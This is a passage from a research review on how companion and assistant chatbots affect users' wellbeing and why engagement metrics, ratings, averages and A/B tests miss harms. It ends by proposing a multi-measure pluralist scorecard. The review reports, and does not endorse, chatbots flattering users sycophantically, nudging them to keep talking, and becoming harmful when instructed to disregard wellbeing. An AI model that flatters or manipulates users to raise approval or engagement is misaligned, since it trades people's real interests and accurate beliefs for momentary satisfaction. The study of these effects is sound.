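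In earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people felt more in the right after a chatbot agreed with them than after it criticized them. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the effect of agreement, but compared it with neutral answers, in a study of 1,099 participants. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had received agreement did not blame the other person more or consider her perspective less than people who had received neutral answers. The questions differed from Cheng and colleagues', but the result suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, and less of it from the flattering one making them sure.

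### Does remembering the user make a difference?

Chatbots increasingly remember their users, but in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), repeated conversations changed how close people felt to a chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalisation did. The study had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some participants the chatbot had no background information, for others it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest it had a profile from a long questionnaire. In the UK trial, notes on earlier conversations had no effect on health or on how much people liked the model, although they made it seem slightly more like a friend.

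Luettgau and colleagues did find that people whose chatbot had their personal details were slightly more likely to follow its advice and had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not. Even so, they were no better off than the hobby group. Five days, or one conversation, is also very little compared with the years of messages and documents a commercial assistant may eventually draw on.

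In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes made conversations more emotional. They changed its instructions to prevent this before the main study, so participants talked to a calmer chatbot than they might have otherwise.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Two linked studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked at how much people use ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

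On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. Neither the averages nor the differences between users are good evidence of an effect, though they seem to point in opposite directions. Everyone used a chatbot, so the average change could reflect holidays or the season. The researchers point this out, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) repeats it.

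Participants also decided how long to talk. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier, sees fewer people, and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't correct for a break-up during the study. ChatGPT might have made his month either worse or better.

The random assignments provide better evidence, and their effects were small. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who could talk about whatever they liked, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot, for the same amount of use. The UK trial also found slightly worse emotional health after emotional topics, but more reliance on the chatbot. The comparison groups differed, though, because the UK participants who didn't discuss emotional matters had to debate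 politics.

For the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than three million real conversations and surveyed about 4,000 users. Very heavy use was again correlated with signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, so an average over all users gives little information about the few who confide in it. As in the trial, the correlation doesn't show whether heavy use causes dependence, but a company could at least identify heavy users and ask how they are.

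### What did Replika users like?

If people who enjoy a chatbot more also fare better with it, a company can use their satisfaction as a rough guide to how well they are doing. *Confiding in AI* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, looked for such a link in data from a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano. It examined 36,027 turns of conversation between 52 people and Replika, a companion chatbot, and labelled 28 kinds of behaviour by users and 16 by the chatbot.

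How much people liked Replika did not correlate with how their wellbeing changed. People who liked it more tended to praise it and talk to it as someone close, but also to express distress, criticise themselves and dwell on negative thoughts. People whose self-esteem, social health or loneliness worsened tended to show a largely different set of signs of distress. Training Replika to produce more of the conversations people liked could therefore encourage users to dwell on their troubles, without reducing the behaviour that accompanied declining wellbeing.

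That remains only a possibility, because the analysis is correlational and a sample of 52 people could easily miss a modest link. With 44 labels tested, a few would also correlate with any outcome by chance. And a correlation of zero would mean that satisfaction doesn't predict wellbeing, not that it is a sign of harm.

The thesis also tested whether a set of written rules would catch bad replies. It ran 32 of Replika's replies, from days when users had disclosed a crisis, through an evaluation based on OpenAI's specification for its models. The evaluation reliably flagged failures to handle the crisis itself, but it often missed bad replies to people who were distressed but not in immediate danger, and it hardly ever flagged sycophancy.

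### Why do some studies find that chatbots help?

Several experiments have found that chatbots make people feel better. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had people either discuss emotional topics with a chatbot in three five-minute conversations or write about the same topics in a journal. Those who talked to the chatbot were happier afterwards. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to talk to a chatbot daily for a week. Loneliness fell after each session, by about 0.2 SD on average, and was significantly lower than in a control group on four of the seven days.

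These results are compatible with the month-long trials because they mostly concern a different length of time. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 40 out of 100 every evening, falls to 35 after she talks to a chatbot, and is back at 40 the next day. Every session helps her, but after a month she is as lonely as before. De Freitas and colleagues' data partly fit this pattern. Loneliness also declined from day to day over the week, but it declined in the control group too, so the chatbot may not have contributed to that decline.

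Temporary relief still has value. A hedonist would count each of the woman's easier evenings as a gain, just like the relief from a painkiller that wears off by morning. Questionnaires given only before and after the month would miss these gains. The month-long results become worrying if the relief fades, as the mood advantage of the relationship-seeking model did, or if it replaces something that would have helped for longer, such as an evening class where she might have made a friend.

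A chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Writing alone about a painful subject may lower people's mood, which would make a chatbot look good by comparison. Talking about a favourite hobby raises people's mood, which makes a conversation about a personal problem look bad. Luettgau and colleagues might have found a benefit if their control group had spent 20 minutes worrying alone, and Heffner and colleagues might have found none if theirs had phoned a friend. The comparison with a journal may be more relevant for someone who has nobody to phone.

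People who choose a chatbot companion also differ from people whom researchers pay to use one. A third of participants in the UK trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. An isolated person might gain more from a companion than the average participant, or be more easily drawn away from other people. Ibrahim and colleagues checked part of this and found that the sycophantic chatbot's main effects did not depend on how strong people's social networks were.

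The trials are least informative about people in serious trouble. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6–8% of participants had worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, but this was as common after a chat about hobbies as after advice. That is reassuring about single conversations with ordinary users. But if months of use caused a breakdown in one person in a thousand, a trial of 2,000 people would include about two such cases, and their scores would hardly change the average.

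## Why do ordinary metrics miss the loss?

A company with hundreds of millions of users can fail to notice that its product makes people worse off, even though it has far more data than any of these trials. More data of the same kind often doesn't help. A loss can stay hidden for several reasons, each of which undermines a different way of measuring success.

### Time spent and return visits

Suppose that after an update, people use a chatbot for 25 minutes a day instead of 20. They may be bringing it more problems because its answers have improved, or it may now end every answer with an offer that they find hard to refuse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions doubled whether the videos got better or only became harder to stop watching. Data from a billion more sessions would let the company estimate the five-minute increase more precisely, but not explain it.

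Anderson and colleagues point out that the better outcome sometimes involves less use. A man who has learned to talk to his sister without a chatbot's help sends it fewer messages, which counts as a failure on a retention metric.

### Immediate ratings

People rate an answer within minutes, but its effects may take weeks to appear. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though each reply may get a good rating.

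Even if the developer asked her six weeks later how things had turned out, it would have only one answer to judge perhaps 60 replies by, and her job, her health and the man himself would also have affected that answer. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training works best with a dense signal, such as a score for every reply. Longer delays make feedback sparser and noisier, and training tends to follow whatever dense signal is available.

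A six-week follow-up would also have come too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release its sycophantic update, which the company withdrew within days.

### Averages

Suppose an update makes 770 people better off by 1 point each and 230 people worse off by 3 points each. The average change is

(770 × 1 − 230 × 3) / 1,000 = +0.08

The company sees a small improvement, although almost a quarter of its users are worse off. These numbers are invented, but in the UK trial 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and an average can easily hide a minority of that size. Some people would accept the update because the total gain exceeds the total loss. Others would not, but they wouldn't see the losses if they looked only at the average.

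The company also can't count the people it has harmed, because it never sees the same person both with and without the update. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what an experiment can reveal. Suppose half of the users given version A do well, and so do half of those given version B. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have taken half of all users from doing badly to doing well and the other half from doing well to doing badly. Even unlimited data from the experiment would fit both possibilities.

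Let a be the share of people who do well with A, and b the share who do well with B. The share harmed by a switch from A to B then lies between

max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b)

If a and b are both 50%, the share of users harmed by the switch could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Knowing more about the users narrows the range. Suppose half of them are new, and that 90% of new users do well with A but only 60% with B. Among long-standing users, the figures are 10% and 40%. The overall average is still 50% for both versions, but the switch must have harmed 30% to 40% of new users and at most 10% of long-standing ones, or 15% to 25% of all users.

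Rare harms are even harder to see in an average. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder. With roughly 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI called the estimates rough, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. But if an update lowered the wellbeing of 0.15% of users by one standard deviation, average wellbeing would fall by only 0.0015 standard deviations.

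### Comparisons pooled from different people

Even if a company cares only about satisfying its users' preferences on average, standard preference training can fail at this when users differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) proves this. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from a single person, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user".

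Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to cope with a difficult father. Answer A explains how to talk to someone with dementia, which is worth 1 to the 19 people whose fathers have dementia and nothing to the others. Answer B is a pleasant generality, worth 0.1 to the other 81 and nothing to the 19. Each person follows the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, in which β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, each of the 19 chooses A about 99% of the time, while each of the 81 chooses B about 62% of the time. B wins 50.5% of all comparisons, so a reward model trained on these comparisons gives it the higher score. Yet the average value is 0.19 for A and 0.081 for B.

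Ordinary metrics miss the loss because comparisons are a poor record of how strongly people feel. The 19 care ten times as much as the 81, but their choices are only about four times as far from fifty-fifty.

Gölz and colleagues measure the problem by distortion, which is the best average value that any system could have achieved divided by the average value that the trained system delivers in the worst case. In the example, the ratio is about 2.3. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

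(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, however many people take part. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

Standard training has a worse guarantee. If the chatbot may choose any answer, distortion can exceed that limit but never the limit's square, which is about 6.4 for β = 5. In practice, developers keep the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot is hardly allowed to give. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the chatbot has to choose between.

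These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure the distortion of any deployed chatbot. Their result also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by pooling users' choices between two anonymous answers. The top-ranked model could be less useful on average than one ranked below it.

A chatbot could avoid the loss in the example by finding out whose father has dementia. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method that uses information about users to give each of many overlapping groups the same distortion guarantee. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. Even a distortion of 1 would mean only that people got what they preferred, which may not be good for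 them.

### Comparisons between users

An A/B test compares users who get one version of a product with users who get another. It therefore misses any loss to people who don't use the product, such as a user's sister, and any loss that falls equally on both groups.

Suppose a dating app tests an assistant that writes people's first messages. Anyone who has it gains 1 point because their messages stand out. But for every 10% of users who have it, everyone on the app loses 0.3 points, because it becomes harder to tell who is sincere. The company gives it to half of its users.

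| | Users with the assistant | Users without it |
|---|---|---|
| During the test | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −1.5 |
| After full release | 1 − 3 = −2 | (nobody) |

The test shows an advantage of 1 point, so the company releases the assistant to everyone and leaves them all 2 points worse off than before. The students who would have preferred a world without TikTok may be in a similar position.

Analysts usually assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people have. Kallus makes this assumption too, so his bounds would not reveal the dating app's mistake. The company could instead give the assistant to everyone in some cities and nobody in others. That would require many cities, and somebody would still have to survey people who don't use the app to include them.

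### Surveys that are too small

A company can record clicks from everyone, so it can detect even a tiny rise in use. Few people answer questions about their wellbeing. The number needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the UK trial, people who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up 0.06 SD below those who discussed politics. For a difference of that size,

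n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0036 ≈ 4,400 people per group

Researchers can reduce this number by also measuring wellbeing at the start. If the correlation between people's first and last scores is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, about 2,200 people per group would be enough. But if only 2% of users answer a survey, the company would have to invite about 110,000 per group.

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of survey answers needed to detect it. A company might release ten updates in a year that each lower wellbeing by 0.02 SD. If the effects add up, its users lose 0.2 SD, about as much as the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with a sycophantic chatbot. But without adjusting for earlier scores, the company would need about 39,000 answers per group to detect the harm from any one update. To detect the average fall of 0.0015 SD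 in the example of rare harm, it would need about 7 million per group. So a survey that finds no significant change is weak evidence that an update was harmless, unless the survey was large enough to detect the changes that matter.

### Data on current users

Suppose 800 of an app's users rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10 and 200 rate it at 3, for an average of 6.2. If the 200 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 7, although nobody is any happier with the app.

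Companies do count departures, but a departure is hard to interpret. In Kallus's examples, a user who stays counts as a good outcome and one who leaves as a bad one, which makes sense for a subscription business. But leaving may be better for the user, since people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported higher wellbeing. One person may quit a companion chatbot because it made her miserable and another because she has made friends, and the company's data would look the same for both.

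An experiment can include people who leave if researchers contact them afterwards, but those who had the worst time may be the least willing to answer.

### A single wellbeing survey

Adding a question such as "How satisfied are you with your life?" would help, but it can still miss the loss because people's answers depend on what they compare their lives with. A man who sees his friends every week may rate his social life 7 out of 10. Two years later, he may see them every other month and mostly talk to a chatbot, but still answer 7 because he has become used to a quieter life.

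We can't tell from his survey answer whether he feels as good as before or feels lonelier but has lowered his standard for a 7. In the first case, a hedonist would say that he has lost nothing.

People's standards can also rise, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspect happened with their sycophantic chatbot. A satisfaction score could then fall even though people's friends behaved as before. Whether the lower score reflects a loss of wellbeing or just a stricter judgement depends partly on one's theory of wellbeing.

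People's expectations also affect their survey answers. This is less of a problem in an A/B test, where people usually don't know which version they have. But a chatbot that keeps telling users how much progress they are making could raise their scores even if they make none. And if a company rewards its teams for higher scores, Goodhart's law applies to the survey too. Scores would be harder to inflate in this way if the survey covered several separate things, including facts such as how often someone sees friends.

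### What do developers test?

Months after it withdrew its sycophantic update, OpenAI published results from two new sets of tests. One checks whether a model's answers encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI included both in its standard pre-release safety review with GPT-5.1. The test conversations are based on difficult examples from real use, and another language model grades the answers. OpenAI says it also uses data from real conversations and user research to find where risks arise.

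Anthropic tests how Claude responds to people who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. When a single message involved a clear risk, Anthropic found that three models it released in late 2025 responded appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so 97.2% of the time. In longer conversations, the rates fell to 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. Testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between these two models.

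Repeating the tests for each new model also shows when something has got worse. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It says it largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems by changing the instructions Claude receives in the Claude app. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in longer conversations.

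These tests are good at finding rare, serious failures that averages hide, but they are less informative about ordinary users. For example, the mental health tests in one of Anthropic's system cards cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but not a user who slowly stops calling her friends.

### What do wellbeing benchmarks measure?

Outside researchers have built broader benchmarks, most of which use simulated users. HumaneBench, by the group Building Humane Technology, has 800 scenarios that test, among other things, whether a chatbot respects people's attention. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most chatbots behaved well by default. But two thirds of the 15 models became harmful when instructed to disregard wellbeing, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. Time spent with a chatbot is an ambiguous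 metric, and a benchmark like this helps because it directly tests how the chatbot tries to keep people talking.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores individual answers, partly by whether they consider long-term effects. This is better than a thumbs-up, but an answer can mention long-term effects without leaving the person better off in the long term. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) prints a rubric that gives referring to principles of flourishing twelve times as much weight as being concise.

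Other benchmarks use whole conversations. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) simulate therapy patients and have language models evaluate the chatbot's side of the conversation. The mPACT benchmark instead has trained psychologists talk to the chatbots, using scenarios that include subtle signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that leading AI developers pay the benchmark's maker, Mpathic, for advice. *EMPATH* (2026) introduces a multilingual safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots and notes that the largest earlier one in its field contained only single-turn English conversations.

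Testing a chatbot over a longer conversation doesn't guarantee a better measure. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, covers many turns but still largely measures immediate approval. It instructs its judge to mark a chatbot down if the user resists its advice, "even if the advice itself seems reasonable". If the brother had bristled at the question about his sister's week, a chatbot that asked it would have lost points.

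The most extensive attempt so far is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which combines 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, 460 for desirable behaviour and 349 for harmful behaviour. A language model generated three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. The researchers ran them on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations of six turns each. In one scenario, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, then stresses that the enrolment deadline is close. The test is whether the chatbot still invites her to weigh her own interests.

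The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The simulated user deliberately tries to make the chatbot fail, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The verdicts are also uncertain, because a language model decided whether each behaviour was present, and a majority of human experts disagreed with it in about one in six of the cases they reviewed.

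| Evaluation | Problem it helps with | Why it helps only partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's mental health tests | Averages that hide rare, serious harm | They mostly cover crises and dependence |
| HumaneBench | Use that may come from weak self-control | It measures what the chatbot does, not why people stay |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Immediate ratings | It scores what an answer says about the long term |
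| MindEval and mPACT | Immediate ratings | They cover one conversation, not the weeks after it |
| ImpactBench | Immediate ratings, and averages that mix teenagers with adults | Its users are simulated and talk for six turns |

Simulated conversations cost little to generate, so these benchmarks can easily be large enough. But they contain no data on people who quit, can't account for how real users' standards shift, and can't show what happens when a whole city adopts a chatbot. ImpactBench includes metrics on relationships and bias, but it scores them from the user's conversation rather than from the lives of other people.

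Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers should eventually relate chatbots' behaviour to measured outcomes in people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests looking for early signs of how people will fare later, such as changes in their sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others. Researchers would still have to follow real users to show that these signs predict later outcomes. If average wellbeing differed by 0.06 SD between users of the models with the best and worst benchmark scores, a trial comparing those models would need about 8,700 participants, or about half as many if it also measured wellbeing at the start.

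## How could a value-pluralist assessment expose the gap?

A trial that reported only a single number could miss a loss even if it followed thousands of real users for a year. If a new version of a chatbot makes people slightly more cheerful and slightly more isolated, the average of the two measures may show no change. Reporting the measures separately reveals both changes but makes it harder to decide whether the new version is better. Philosophers who believe there are several basic goods have long argued over how to compare them, and their arguments are directly relevant to designing an assessment.

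### Three claims called pluralism

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic goods that cannot be reduced to one. Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them. PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism* counts W. D. Ross among the philosophers who recognise several basic, irreducible duties. Monists, such as hedonists, recognise only one basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes monism as simple but notes that it may miss part of our ethical lives. Pluralists have to explain how their values relate to one another and how anyone can compare them.

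Welfare pluralism is narrower than value pluralism, because it concerns only what makes a life go well for the person living it. Objective-list theorists typically accept it, as do those who combine a list with enjoyment or desire. A person can hold one view without the other. For example, a hedonist about wellbeing might think that only pleasure makes the brother's life go better for him, but still be a pluralist about value because she thinks a fair division of the work between him and his sister also matters in itself.

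Pluralism can also mean that people hold different values. A monist can accept this, just as doctors can disagree about a dose when only one dose is right. AI researchers who write about pluralistic alignment usually mean this kind of disagreement. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) summarises a scheme by Sorensen and colleagues with three ways for a model to respond to it. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts whichever perspective someone asks for. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the spread of opinion in a population, so if 70% of people think that adult children should house their ageing parents, about 70% of its answers would agree. A model could match opinion perfectly and still flatter everyone who asked it about a quarrel, so representing people's values well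 doesn't guarantee that they end up better off.

### Comparing goods that share no unit

Incommensurable things "lack a common measure", as Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses a stricter sense, in which two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The argument that these are incommensurable has three premises:

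1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

If the two original careers had been exactly equal, the rise in salary would have made the better-paid one the better career. It does not, so they were not equal.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and the person just can't tell. Others think that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes that two things can compare in a fourth way, by being "on a par", which is different from being equal and from being impossible to compare.

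Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Her argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang finds it implausible that one small difference in creativity could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she works back up the line and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics dispute this, and the reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. Chang argues that her cases aren't borderline cases of that kind.

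An assessor does not have to settle this dispute, but Chang's view explains how someone could reason about two chatbots without first deciding how much friendship a good mood is worth. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits a preference either way. If two chatbots are on a par, two users could study the same results and choose different ones without either making a mistake.

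### Does pluralism rule out a utility function?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function u gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. In Raz's example, neither the legal career nor the musical career is better, so u must give them the same number. It must also give the improved legal career a higher number than the original, and therefore a higher number than the musical career. But the improved legal career is not better than the musical one, so no u can match all three judgements.

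This argument depends on goods being incommensurable, not on how many there are. Someone might believe in two basic goods, knowledge k and pleasure p, and think that a unit of knowledge is always worth two of pleasure. That person is a pluralist but still has a usable utility function, u = 2k + p. Berlin makes the stronger claim that there are no such exchange rates between basic goods.

Even if he is right, a partial ranking remains. Suppose that reasonable people can give mood anywhere between 40% and 60% of the weight and relationships the rest. Three versions of a chatbot score as follows:

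| Version | Mood | Relationships | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A and B both beat C under every permitted weighting. Whether A or B is better depends on the weights, because A does best when mood counts most and B does best when relationships do. Raising A's mood score to 6.1 improves it, but not enough to beat B under every weighting, which is the same pattern as with the two careers. Berlin's kind of pluralism therefore rules out a complete ranking but still allows many definite verdicts, including that nobody should release C. A partial ranking does lose some information. Chang points out that it underdescribes the attitudes a person can reasonably take, since it treats options that are on a par the same as options that are incomparable.

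Spizzirri accepts that a system can keep a list of the options that no other option beats in every respect, and that this improves on a single score. The objection is that the system eventually has to act, and must then pick one option by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, but less serious for an assessment, which can conclude that A and B both beat C and that neither beats the other. The company still has to release something, but it can give its reasons openly without claiming that the other option was worse.

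Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot even identify incommensurability. If so, people will have to look for cases of it themselves.

### How to build the assessment

Suppose a company plans to release a warmer version of its chatbot. For three months, it randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one.

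Its staff first choose which goods to assess. *Positive Alignment* names several that recur across many cultures, including bodily and psychological safety, the ability to form relationships, agency, and making sense of one's life, though it acknowledges that not everyone accepts even these. The staff pick mood, true belief, relationships and self-direction, because a warmer chatbot could plausibly affect all four. Self-direction here means how far users make their own decisions and can carry them out without the chatbot. The staff publish the list before seeing any results, so that nobody can quietly drop a good if its results are bad.

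Each good needs more than one kind of measure. *Well-being policy evaluation methodology based on WE pluralism* (Kato, 2023) reports little correlation between objective indicators and people's own reports in a Japanese index covering 1,021 municipalities. The index compares places, so this doesn't show that the two diverge within one person's life, but it is a reason not to substitute one for the other. For relationships, the staff could ask users how satisfied they are, count how often they see friends, and put a few questions to a friend who has agreed to take part. For true belief, they could ask a user what his partner thinks about a recent argument and compare his answer with hers. For self-direction, they could ask him to draft a difficult message on his own, then ask two months later whether he still stands by it.

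The staff also record users' approval, from thumbs-up ratings and choices between answers, but they treat it as a possible sign of benefit and not as one of the goods. Even a desire theorist should accept this, because users usually give a thumbs-up before anyone knows whether they will get what they want.

Each invented result below is the score with the new version minus the score with the old one, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

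| | After one week | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | +8 | +8 |
| Mood | +5 | +3 |
| True belief | −1 | −2 |
| Relationships | 0 | −3 |
| Self-direction | 0 | −2 |

After a week, the update looks like a clear success with one small flaw. The losses in relationships and self-direction appear only later, because friendships and unpractised skills fade slowly.

These figures compare two versions of the chatbot, so the losses are benefits that users missed. To find out whether the chatbot also harmed them, the company needs a third group without it.

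Measuring more things also produces more false alarms. With five independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one shows a significant difference when nothing has changed. Lowering the threshold to 1% for each measure reduces that chance to about 5%. The company then needs about 50% more users to detect the same effects, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

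### Why keep the scores apart?

The five scores after three months add up to +4, which suggests that the company should release the update. Without the approval score, the total is −4. The conclusion about people's wellbeing therefore depends on whether the total includes how much they liked the answers. If the other four scores are weighted equally, the total is positive whenever approval has more than half the weight of each of them.

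The new version is better on mood and the old one is better on the other three goods, so we can't rank them without weighting the goods. If someone gives the other three equal weight, she should favour the new version only if mood matters to her more than 7/3 times (about 2.3 times) as much as each of them. Telling her this threshold is more useful than giving her a total, because she can judge whether mood matters that much to her.

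Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. If the staff had measured mood on a scale from 0 to 10, the same improvement would have counted as +0.3 and the total for the four goods would have been −6.7. Dividing each score by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary units, but this choice is also arbitrary, because a standard deviation reflects how much people differ, and they may differ very little in something that matters a great deal to all of them.

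Kato proposes a method for public policies that does add up the scores. It calculates

W = r × W(narrow group) + (1 − r) × W(wide group)

where r is the weight given to the narrower group, such as a family compared with its town. A gain of x is worth 1 − e^(−x), and a loss of the same size counts exactly twice as much, at −2 × (1 − e^(−x)). Suppose that an update gives users a gain of 1 and costs the people around them 0.5. The users' part is then about +0.63 and the other people's part about −0.79. With r at 0.5 the total is about −0.08, and with r at 0.8 it is about +0.35. Someone who saw only the total would not know that the verdict turned on r. Kato notes that the weight drops out if the two groups agree, but where they disagree, the two separate figures are the most informative part of the result.

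Adding or multiplying scores can also hide a disagreement within one person's life. Kato describes hybrid theories on which wellbeing depends both on a thing's objective value and on the person's attitude to it. The man with the companion chatbot no longer misses his friends. Suppose friendship has an objective value of 4 and his attitude to it is 0. Losing his friends lowers his wellbeing by 4 if the theory adds the two numbers, but not at all if it multiplies them. A scorecard that records both that he has lost his friends and that he doesn't mind lets readers apply either theory.

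The staff can also use the disagreement between the scores to look for an update that avoids the trade-off. Approval and mood rose while relationships and self-direction fell, so they might check whether the losses are concentrated among people who live alone, or among those who ask the chatbot to write their messages. They could then test another version that is just as warm but asks about the other person before it drafts anything. If that version keeps the gain in mood and removes the losses in relationships and self-direction without making anything else worse, it is better than the first update however the scores are weighted.

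When no such option exists, the company can show users what happened to each good and ask which version they would choose for the coming year. A man recovering from depression may accept a little less contact with friends for easier evenings, while someone whose marriage is under strain may not. Their answers are stated preferences, with the usual weaknesses, but they are better informed than a thumbs-up because people can see what each version does over three months. The company also needs to ask friends and partners separately, because a user can't accept a loss on their behalf.

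### The UK trial as a scorecard

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial measured enough different things to fill in part of such a scorecard. The signs show how people who had the relationship-seeking chatbot compared with people who had the relationship-avoiding one.

| | Sign |
|---|---|
| Approval (how engaging and likeable it was) | + |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +, but shrinking |
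| Emotional health after a month | no detectable difference |
| Relationships (loneliness and social contact) | no detectable difference |
| Self-direction (reliance and sadness at parting) | − |
| Accurate beliefs about other people | no main outcome |
| Effects on friends and family | no main outcome |

Approval alone would favour the relationship-seeking chatbot, but the rows about health and relationships show no detectable benefit.

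The minus sign for self-direction is debatable, because relying on a chatbot does not always reduce self-direction, and the trial did not test whether people became worse at managing without one. A pluralist who thinks the extra reliance was harmless would enter a zero instead. The signs also don't show the size of an effect, so a full scorecard would add the estimates and their confidence intervals.

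The steering that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic in tests, so true belief is one of the goods most likely to have suffered, yet its row is one of the empty ones. A total score would have hidden this gap.

### Richer standards than preference

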